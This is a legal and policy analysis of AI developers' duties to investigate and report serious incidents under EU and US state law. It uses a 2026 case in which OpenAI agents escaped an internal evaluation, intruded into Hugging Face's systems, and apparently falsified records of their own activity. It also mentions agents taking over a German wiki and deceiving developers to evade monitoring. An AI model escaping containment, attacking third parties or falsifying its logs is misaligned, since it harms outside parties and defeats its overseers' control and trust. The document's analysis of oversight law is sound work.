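# When an AI developer must investigate a serious incident: the reasonable-suspicion standard and the resources it takes

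## What the duty to investigate is and who owes it

An AI developer's duty to investigate a serious incident is its obligation to find out whether and how its model contributed to a grave harm, such as a death, a cyberattack or the failure of a power grid. The main recent laws and codes that bear on this duty are the European Union's AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages; the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary companion to the Act from July 2025; and the laws of California, New York and Illinois on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. All of them provide for reports to a public authority, in some cases on suspicion rather than proof. They are much less explicit about the investigation needed before a developer can make a useful report.

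That inquiry falls to the developer mainly because it has the records. A hospital whose network goes down can see the damage, but the prompts, the model's outputs, the exact version in use and the state of its safeguards that day are usually recorded on the developer's servers. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its security team had caught the intruder and shut it out, but the newsletter writer harmoniousdiscourse points out in *The Courtesy Regime* that the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI supplied the answer five days later. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, recount that the agents ran on two of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, during an internal evaluation. This case is extreme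 because OpenAI was itself running the agents. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, the developer may have no logs.

### Four duties and where they come from

Developers have four separate duties in such cases, though discussions tend to conflate them: keeping track, investigating, reporting and correcting. Keeping track means collecting and storing information about what a model does and what happens around it. Investigating means using that information, and whatever else the developer can find, to work out what happened, what the model contributed and why. Reporting means passing the findings, or the suspicion, to an authority. Correcting means repairing the harm where possible and changing the model or its safeguards to prevent a recurrence. A company can fulfil one of these duties without the others. For example, it might log everything but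 never read the logs, or submit a report on time without ever learning the cause.

The AI Act divides the duties between separate provisions because it regulates models and systems separately. A model is the trained network itself, and a system is a product that uses AI, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable general-purpose models. A provider is a company that develops a model or system and places it on the market. Providers of these models must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" the relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to the wording reproduced in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary. A serious incident is, roughly, an incident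 or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four listed kinds of harm. Providers report to the AI Office, the body within the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

*Article 73* of the same European Union Act sets out the duties for high-risk AI systems. A system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, including education and the administration of justice. Providers that sign the Code of Practice take on further commitments for their general-purpose models under Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

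| Duty | Article 55(1)(c), for models with systemic risk | Commitment 9, for signatories of the Code | Article 73, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep track | Express | Express; sources include police and media reports, social media and incident databases | Elsewhere: Article 72 deals with monitoring after a system reaches the market |
| Investigate | No express duty | Express, in Measure 9.2 | Express, in paragraph 6 |
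| Report | To the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Same recipients, with fixed deadlines | To the national market surveillance authority, or for some providers the AI Office |
| Correct | Only a duty to report possible corrective measures | The same, while Measure 1.2 adds a commitment to address incidents "as appropriate" | Express, in paragraph 6 |

The gap in the first column matters most, because Article 55(1)(c) is the binding law for the developers of the most capable models. The argument that a provider need only report information it already holds is weak, because a provider can hardly propose measures against an incident without knowing why it happened, and "relevant information" about an incident would normally include its cause. The Commission's reporting template supports this reading. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template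 for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes a form, dated 4 November 2025, whose fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires. That information includes a root cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and the safeguards that failed, which a provider cannot complete without investigating. However, the template is a means of showing compliance and cannot add a duty to the Act, so the depth of inquiry that Article 55(1)(c) requires must still be inferred.

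Measure 9.2 of the Code closes much of the gap for signatories, who "will investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents". The stated purpose is to inform the provider's assessment of systemic risk, so the investigation is partly a way for the provider to learn about the model. Signatories commit to investigating but do not guarantee findings, since they supply the listed information to the best of their knowledge and record any items they lack.

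Article 73 has the most detailed wording. After reporting a serious incident, the provider must "without delay, perform the necessary investigations", including a risk assessment and corrective action. It must cooperate with the authorities throughout, and must inform them before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Commitment 9 has no equivalent notice requirement, although retraining or patching a general-purpose model can destroy evidence just as easily.

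Article 73 expressly requires a provider to investigate only after it has reported an incident. But the provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and it would rarely get that far without some earlier inquiry. The same is true for general-purpose models. The amount of suspicion that triggers a report therefore strongly influences how much early investigation a company does.

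### Who is covered

The AI Act applies to providers that place systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The rule appears in Article 2 of Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act. The Act therefore applies to an American developer that sells access to its model in Europe.

Few companies owe the duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote in July 2025 that they had assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that estimates suggested hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to adjust it. If the Commission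 does not, the duty will apply to much smaller firms than the drafters had in mind. The Code allows small and medium-sized companies to comply in simplified ways, which may include exemptions from some reporting commitments.

An incident involving an AI agent, which takes actions over many steps with little human supervision, can trigger duties under one regime but not the other. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. If a travel-booking agent causes harm, the company that built it may therefore owe nothing under Article 73, while the developer of the underlying model owes the duties in Article 55(1)(c) if the model carries systemic risk. When one company builds both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model it runs on, a July 2026 EU amendment generally requires it to send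 its Article 73 reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

The scope of the duty is least clear for models that are not yet on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, and the Hugging Face intrusion began in an internal test. Anselm Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the incident therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, disagree, but warn that future incidents may fall outside the rules. The news service MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that it is unclear how the exemption applies to a model that escapes a closed test and attacks real systems.

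The exemption looks strong for the unreleased model alone, but weaker for the incident as a whole, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved and was publicly available. Signatories to the Code have less room to argue for the exemption, since Commitment 9 covers "the entire model lifecycle", which under the Code includes development before release. But a voluntary code cannot widen the scope of the Act, and a provider in this position can't be certain whether the exemption applies until the Commission or a court rules.

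OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office anyway. It later filed an EU incident report about its agents' takeover of a German wiki. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, nobody has specified which obligation that report was meant to meet. So a report is poor evidence that the provider believed it had a duty to file one.

### What signing the Code changes

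The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, but providers may use other appropriate methods (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A company that signs therefore has the same legal duty under Article 55(1)(c) as before, along with an agreed account of how it will meet that duty.

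Under that account, a signatory accepts Measure 9.2's express commitment to investigate. It also commits to fund its incident processes in proportion to how severe the incident is and how large a part its model played, directly or indirectly. It must give named levels of its organisation responsibility for managing systemic risk, including the response to serious incidents. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these last provisions and adds a checklist for companies.

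A provider that has not signed the Code must still keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay. It has no fixed timetable, but it must persuade the AI Office that its own method is good enough. The Code is the obvious standard for judging that method, and a non-signatory that uses the Commission's template will supply much the same information as a signatory. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August.

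### Whether Article 73 applies yet

In September 2025 the European Commission announced that the rules in Article 73 would apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the amending regulation of July 2026, complicated this by postponing Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the test for high-risk systems and most of the requirements for them. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter and the Omnibus does not defer it by name, so under the Act's general rule it has applied since 2 August 2026.

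In practice, Article 73 probably doesn't apply to any systems yet, because it binds only providers of high-risk systems and the provisions that make a system high-risk are not yet applicable. A regulator could reply that the criteria are already in the Act and that an authority can use them to identify high-risk systems, but this would impose one duty of the high-risk regime long before the rest. Older systems may stay outside the regime for even longer, because the Act's high-risk rules will apply to most systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

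The guidance is also unfinished. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) did not appear until that September and was open for comment until 7 November. Its aims include early warning of harmful patterns and clear accountability for providers. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission appears not to have published one by early December. The draft covers only Article 73, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) stresses, and does not address Article 55(1)(c). Its reading of "serious incident" may still carry some weight there, because both provisions use the same defined term.

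### The two premises of the Code

A recital in the European Commission's safety chapter bases its incident commitments on two premises, one of which is that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without some such assurance, a company's lawyers would have good reason to discourage any inquiry that might produce a reportable finding. However, the recital only records what the signatories recognise, and gives them no immunity from fines under the Act or from lawsuits by victims. act legal compares the principle to data breach notification under EU privacy law, where a report does not automatically lead to sanctions, and adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

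The other premise is that a provider cannot reconstruct an incident solely from information it gathers afterwards. The relevant information is often dispersed, and it may be fragmentary or gone by the time the provider learns of the harm. A company may have deleted the conversation on its usual schedule, or replaced the model version that produced it. According to the Code, providers therefore need processes for tracking and documenting this information before anything goes wrong. The duty to investigate thus depends in practice on the duty to keep track. After the summer's hacking incidents, senior Commission officials similarly said that developers should have tools in place to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

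### The American state laws

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, a narrower class of events than the EU's serious incidents. These are mainly reporting laws, so a duty to investigate has to be inferred from them. Some duty can be inferred, because a developer must find out something about an event to tell whether it qualifies or to describe it to an authority. That duty does not obviously extend to a full root cause analysis, or to work after the report is submitted. It also applies only where there is a duty to report. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting an incident like the one at Hugging Face was not mandatory. If they are right, reporting laws did not require OpenAI to investigate it either.

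## Which events count as serious incidents

Most of a developer's duties begin only when an event meets a legal definition. The EU's definition covers four kinds of harm, and the Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches. California, New York and Illinois share a much narrower definition, most of which applies only after someone has been hurt or a disaster has happened. All these definitions work badly when a model does something alarming but causes little measurable harm, as in most of the escapes and intrusions AI companies disclosed in 2026.

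### The EU's four kinds of harm

Under point 49 of the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a "serious and irreversible" disruption to the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
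- serious harm to property or the environment.

Read literally, the infrastructure wording excludes serious disruptions that are later reversed. If a model's error cuts off a city's electricity for six hours and engineers then restore it, the event counts only if it also causes one of the other harms, such as the death of a patient on a ventilator. A similar definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, covers any disruption of critical infrastructure and any injury. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the two definitions side by side.

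The wording on fundamental rights doesn't include the word "serious", so taken literally it would cover one unlawful decision about one job applicant. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems requires providers to report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights under the EU Charter on a large scale. The examples include recruitment tools that discriminate, credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions, and biometric systems that frequently misidentify people from certain backgrounds. Because the guidance is for high-risk systems, the developer of a general-purpose model can cite it only by analogy.

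### Cyberattacks and stolen weights

Measure 9.3 of the Code, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, sets reporting deadlines for the Act's four kinds of harm and for "a serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The Code's glossary defines exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or the model itself, so unauthorised access may count as exfiltration even if nobody copies the weights.

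This addition fits awkwardly with the Act. A stolen file of weights is not a malfunctioning AI system, and the theft may not cause any of the four harms. The glossary also provides that the Act's definition prevails when the Code uses a term defined in Article 3, such as "serious incident". A provider could therefore argue that Measure 9.3 merely sets a shorter deadline for breaches that also cause one of the four harms. That reading is possible for cyberattacks in general, but it would give the express mention of weights little purpose, because stealing them rarely injures anyone by itself.

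The Commission takes the wider view. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the Commission has clarified, in non-binding guidance, that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. A company that has signed the Code would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading, though a company that has not signed has a better argument for it.

### The narrower American definition

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, uses the term "critical safety incident" and lists four categories:

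- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

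New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition as California and take effect at the start of 2027. An earlier version of the New York law set its threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues note that the state replaced this with California's definition in the final amendments.

Three of the four categories require actual harm, while the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt. For a catastrophic risk, the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators amended the bill to limit certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm".

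The differences are easiest to see with hypothetical events:

| Event | AI Act definition | Code, Measure 9.3 | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Probably not covered | Covered, on the Commission's reading | Not covered |
| A chatbot's advice contributes to one user's death | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered, unless the developer had lost control of the model |
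| An agent breaks into a company and causes modest costs | Doubtful | Covered if the breach is serious | Covered only if it meets the deception test |
| A model deceives its developer to evade monitoring and no harm follows | Not covered | Not covered, though it may be a near miss | Covered if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk and no evaluation was designed to elicit it |

The American laws are narrower overall, but they cover some incidents that EU law does not. For example, a developer that catches its model deceiving its monitors in ordinary use might have to report it to California but not to the AI Office.

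China's mandate instead covers illegal content and illegal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) names China and the EU as the only jurisdictions that had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The provider must also report users who use the service for illegal activities. These duties can therefore apply to a single output that harms nobody, but may not apply to a serious accident that involves no illegal content or use. The measures also exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they generally do not cover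 a model in internal testing.

### Indirect harm

A general-purpose model is usually several steps away from any injury. For example, another company builds a product on the model, a hospital buys the product, a doctor relies on its wrong reading of a scan, and the patient gets the wrong treatment. The Act's definition covers such a case because it includes the word "indirectly", but the Act sets no minimum for how much the model must have contributed.

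The American laws use narrower language. Their harm categories refer to events that "result in" or "cause" death or injury, and do not include the word "indirectly". The exception is California's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires only that the model materially contribute to the harm. A court might read the other categories broadly too, but a developer could credibly argue that they exclude a death caused mainly by a user's own decisions.

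Harm from one model is hard to count when it is spread across many people or deployments, and Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. Suppose a model gives slightly wrong dosage advice to ten thousand users, and each feels unwell for a day. No single case amounts to serious harm to a person's health. The Code allows a signatory to combine several similar serious incidents in one report, but it has no rule for when minor harms add up to one serious incident.

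### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The AI Act has no such category. Its definition of a serious incident requires that harm has occurred, so a near miss alone does not have to be reported under the Act.

Signatories must still consider near misses internally. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, lists three measures under which signatories use near misses to identify systemic risks, to decide whether their whole safety framework needs reassessment, and to decide whether to update their report on a particular model. Hennis does not count Measure 9.2, which requires a report on an actual serious incident to include any connected patterns the signatory has detected, such as data on near misses. The AI Office may therefore learn about near misses only after a related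 serious incident has occurred.

Several researchers want near misses to be reportable in their own right. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, makes this its first recommendation. The main argument, from Arnold and Llerena, is that governments learn little from a law limited to mass harm that they would not learn anyway. Other high-risk industries already track near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

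The main argument against counting near misses is that there could be too many of them. Developers constantly block harmful requests, and many of those could be described as serious incidents that almost happened. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Arnold and Llerena would handle the volume by asking for very little in each report and keeping the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. That seems workable for rare events, such as a model escaping from a test, but it would work less well for everyday attempts at misuse unless the law also set a minimum severity.

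### Models still inside the company

The Act's definitions reinforce the exemption in Article 2(8) for research, testing and development before release. Under Article 3, a model used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before it reaches the market is not a general-purpose AI model. A company becomes a model's provider only by placing it on the market, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, Zhang Ying concludes from these definitions that the duties for general-purpose models, including incident reporting, apply only to models on the market. That leaves out models that a company is still testing and doesn't intend to release.

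The Commission at least partly disagrees. It told Soares, as reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risk from the start of the large pre-training run, the main phase of training, until the model is retired. This works best for a model that is later released, since the provider can treat all of its development as one lifecycle. But a provider that must report incidents without undue delay cannot wait to see whether the model is released. If early incidents count, they must count while the release is still undecided, which is hard to reconcile with definitions that depend on the model being placed on the market.

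The Commission has also told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, even if the model never goes on sale, and that it would decide case by case. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. This argument has some merit, because a company that uses an unreleased model to write its commercial software gets commercial value from the model. However, the definition of placing on the market requires the company to "supply" the model, which normally means providing it to someone else. The drafters also expressly included a company's "own use" in Article 3's definition of putting into service, which applies only to AI systems and only to use in the EU, but did not include similar wording for models.

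The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary test of an AI system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A model's accidental escape from its test environment hardly fits this definition. On the literal wording, a developer whose model escapes by accident may therefore keep the exemption, even though one that deliberately tests a system among the public loses it.

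That result is hard to defend as policy. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that nobody should read the Act as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can act against a model that its developer is still testing, because the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to say soon how it interprets the Act and thinks a case-by-case approach is too uncertain. Lagodinsky says the Act will need updating if the exemption turns out to be broad.

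California's definition of a critical safety incident has less of this problem, because none of its four categories depends on whether the model has been released. Arnold and Llerena apply it to an unreleased model.

### The Hugging Face incident under state law

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability when the agents left their closed test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to attack a real company.

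Only California's law was in force at the time, but the result should be much the same under all three laws. Arnold and Llerena rule out the categories that require actual harm, because there was no physical injury and the financial damage was limited. The weights category therefore doesn't apply, whatever happened to the weights. The catastrophe category doesn't apply because the damage was far below a billion dollars. The loss-of-control category doesn't apply because the law counts lost control only if someone dies or is injured. This exclusion is the most striking, since agents that break out of a test and attack a third party seem a clear example of lost control.

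That leaves deception, which Arnold and Llerena divide into three elements, all of which the incident must meet.

The first element is whether the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information, which looks deceptive. But they may have just been using every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, according to Mission Local, an outside inquiry found that agents had falsified some records of their own activity. The evidence for this element now looks considerably stronger than it did when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

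The law also excludes some evaluations. Arnold and Llerena read this exclusion narrowly, and the wording supports them, because it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability on set tasks, and as far as Arnold and Llerena know, nobody designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report by the public broadcaster KQED, reads the exclusion more broadly and states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

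The last element, that the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena consider the incident quite remote from the mass injury or damage that the law has in mind. They add that most improvements in AI capability raise the potential consequences of what agents do, so greater capability alone can't be enough. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control as ways a catastrophe could happen, and the incident involved both. It was therefore the right type of event, and the remaining dispute is whether it showed that an event of that type could plausibly become catastrophic.

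California's officials decided that the hack "did not meet the threshold", as Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August. He spoke before the outside inquiry published its findings, when there was less evidence about deception. The conclusion is still defensible, because doubt about catastrophic risk is enough on its own to keep the hack out of the category.

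The deception test also affects how much a developer has to investigate. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk has increased, without information that reporting is supposed to produce. A careful investigation may reveal a duty to report that the developer might never discover if it stopped early. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, believes that an earlier, stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident.

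### The same incident under EU law

The European case depends on whether the models were within the Act's scope and whether the event caused one of the listed harms.

Küsters and others who think the exemption applies can point to a fact that emerged after the first disclosures. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, the model with the largest confirmed part in the attack was a research model that OpenAI used only in-house. This weakens the argument that the event was in scope because GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part. The argument could still hold, because the Act covers indirect contributions and does not require the model on the market to have played the largest part. How much GPT-5.6 Sol did would matter a great deal.

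Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably does not cover the attack, because it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. Whether it infringed fundamental rights depends partly on whether the intruders took personal data. In July, KQED reported that it was still unclear whether they had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. If they took personal data, a regulator could argue that this breached data protection law, which exists to protect a fundamental right. Even then, the Commission's draft guidance would suggest asking whether the interference with that right was significant and large in scale.

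Bastians and Herbosch nevertheless hold that the incident was reportable in the EU. The strongest support for that conclusion is the Code, which OpenAI has signed. A successful intrusion into another company's systems is an obvious candidate for a "serious cybersecurity breach", and Commitment 9 covers the whole model lifecycle. The case under the Act alone is much weaker, because both the exemption and the list of harms count against it. So under a literal reading of the Code, a signatory probably had to report the incident, but it is doubtful that a company that has not signed would have had to. The AI Office opened an investigation after finding OpenAI's disclosure insufficient.

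OpenAI's other reports do little to clarify which incidents count as serious. Hennis compares the OpenAI agents' takeover of the German wiki with the Act's definition and finds no obvious match: nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, no published account points to a breach of fundamental rights obligations, and filling a dormant wiki with agents' messages falls far short of serious property damage. OpenAI reported the takeover anyway, but it filed no formal report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that there was no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says EU rules required one but concedes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

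## How much suspicion is enough

A developer rarely has proof at the start. It may have a newspaper story, a call from the police or an odd pattern in a customer's account, and must decide whether that is enough to oblige it to act. The laws set the threshold with short phrases such as "reasonable likelihood" and "reasonable belief". These phrases differ in how strong the evidence must be, but more in what it must show. It may have to show that the model probably caused some harm, or that an event meeting every part of a legal definition has occurred. Courts do not appear to have interpreted any of these phrases in an AI case, so developers have to work out their meaning from the wording and from older laws with similar language.

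### What a developer must suspect

Measure 9.3 of the European Commission's Code of Practice applies when signatories "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" a causal relationship between their model and one of the listed harms. Commentators such as act legal shorten this to "reasonable suspicion", which is easy to misread because in American law it is a technical term for the grounds police need to stop someone. The act legal summary of the deadlines also mentions suspicion only for infrastructure disruptions and deaths, but the Code repeats its wording for every group of harms, including cyberattacks.

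The Code's wording is clumsy because it attaches likelihood to the act of suspecting a link rather than to the link itself. It could mean that a signatory must report when it suspects a link and the facts make that link reasonably likely. It could also set a lower bar, requiring a report once the signatory suspects that a link might be reasonably likely. The first reading is closer to Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, which uses very similar language.

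Article 73 has two reporting thresholds. For most serious incidents, the provider of a high-risk system must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If someone has died, it must report "as soon as it suspects" a causal relationship. The rule on deaths omits the word "reasonable", so a sincere suspicion with little evidence could be enough. The Code gives signatories a different deadline for deaths but the same threshold as for other harms.

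Article 55(1)(c), the binding duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk, has no suspicion standard. Recital 115, which explains the duty, refers to cases where the development or use of a model "causes a serious incident". This gives a provider that has not signed the Code more room for delay than a signatory has, because it could argue that it has no duty until it has established causation. That argument is weak, because a recital cannot override the article it explains, and a duty to keep track of incidents would achieve little if it began only after the provider had proved its own model responsible.

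The American laws apply their test to the event as a whole. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report once it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or once it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same "reasonable belief" wording, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

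California's law does not mention suspicion. In the text from AGORA's collection of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the duty to report begins on "discovering the critical safety incident". The state's reporting form must also include the reasons the incident qualifies. This suggests that the developer has already concluded that it does, but New York requires the same reasons on its form and expressly accepts a reasonable belief.

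| Provision | Trigger | What the evidence must point to | Actual belief or objective facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Measure 9.3 | "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" | A causal link between the model and a listed harm | Probably both |
| Article 73, general rule | A causal link or its "reasonable likelihood" | A causal link between the system and a serious incident | Mainly facts, which the provider must have established |
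| Article 73, deaths | "as soon as it suspects" | A causal relationship between the system and the incident | Actual suspicion |
| Article 55(1)(c) | None stated | A serious incident | Not stated |
| New York | A determination, or facts supporting a "reasonable belief" | That a critical safety incident has occurred | Either one |
| Illinois | Facts supporting a "reasonable belief" | That a critical safety incident has occurred | Facts the developer has learned |
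| California | "discovering" the incident | That a critical safety incident has occurred | Unclear |

Suppose hackers permanently destroy the control equipment of a regional water supplier. A developer then finds that, a week earlier, a customer had asked its model detailed questions about the same equipment. Under the Code, the developer probably has to report, because it has a specific reason to suspect that its model helped cause a disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the American laws, even certainty about the model's role would not be enough. The facts would also have to support a belief that the event fits a statutory category, for example because the model carried out the attack without meaningful human oversight and more than 50 people died.

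The last column of the table matters most when a company has damaging facts but draws no conclusion from them. In New York, a developer cannot avoid the duty by declining to make a determination, because the second trigger depends on what a reasonable person would believe from the facts, though the developer must have learned those facts. Under the Code, a signatory could say that it never suspected anything. A regulator would probably reply that a company with facts that make a link reasonably likely must have suspected one, or that its denial is not credible. The Code's text would be safer if it also covered a signatory that has reason to suspect a link.

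### How likely is "reasonably likely"?

Neither the Act nor the Code gives a number. The nearest thing to an official explanation is the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73. Under that guidance, a malfunction counts as causal if the harm would not have occurred without it, or if the harm would be "reasonably likely respectively more probable not to have occurred". "More probable" may mean more probable than not, which would put the threshold above 50 per cent, or may only restate "reasonably likely".

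The guidance does not cover general-purpose models, but Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) suggests that companies subject to both regimes may use it as a reference point. A developer that wants to wait could therefore cite the guidance to support a 50 per cent threshold.

A "more likely than not" threshold is probably too high. Signatories have as little as two days to report some incidents, and nobody could reliably show in that time that a model probably caused a power cut. Similar wording also set a lower threshold in *Sivakumaran* (1988), a British asylum case. The House of Lords asked whether there was a "reasonable degree of likelihood" that the applicants would face persecution, which required less than a balance of probabilities.

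The history of Article 73 gives some idea of the lower limit. The article closely follows Article 87 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which has the same general 15-day deadline and the same "as soon as it suspects" rule for deaths. But a device manufacturer must report once a causal relationship is "reasonably possible", while the AI Act refers to a reasonable likelihood. If the change was deliberate, a bare possibility that a model was responsible is not enough. The most defensible reading of the AI standard is therefore more than a realistic possibility but less than an even chance, supported by specific evidence.

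### Suspicion and the duty to investigate

Read literally, the Code requires a signatory to report a suspicion but not to investigate it. Measure 9.3 requires a report when a signatory suspects a causal link. Measure 9.2 commits signatories to investigate "serious incidents", and the Act counts an event as a serious incident only if an AI system actually led to the harm. A signatory could therefore report its suspicion, wait for someone else to confirm it, and claim to have kept all its commitments.

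There is nevertheless a good argument that signatories must investigate on suspicion. The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8, which covers responsibility for risk within companies, interprets the commitment using the ordinary meaning of its words, their context and their purpose, as is standard in EU law. The report also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should be read so that it has a practical effect. The same methods can be applied to Commitment 9.

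Measure 9.2 requires signatories to investigate the "causes" of serious incidents, which ordinarily means looking for causes they do not yet know. If the duty began only after a provider had shown that its model caused the harm, the most important question would already have been answered.

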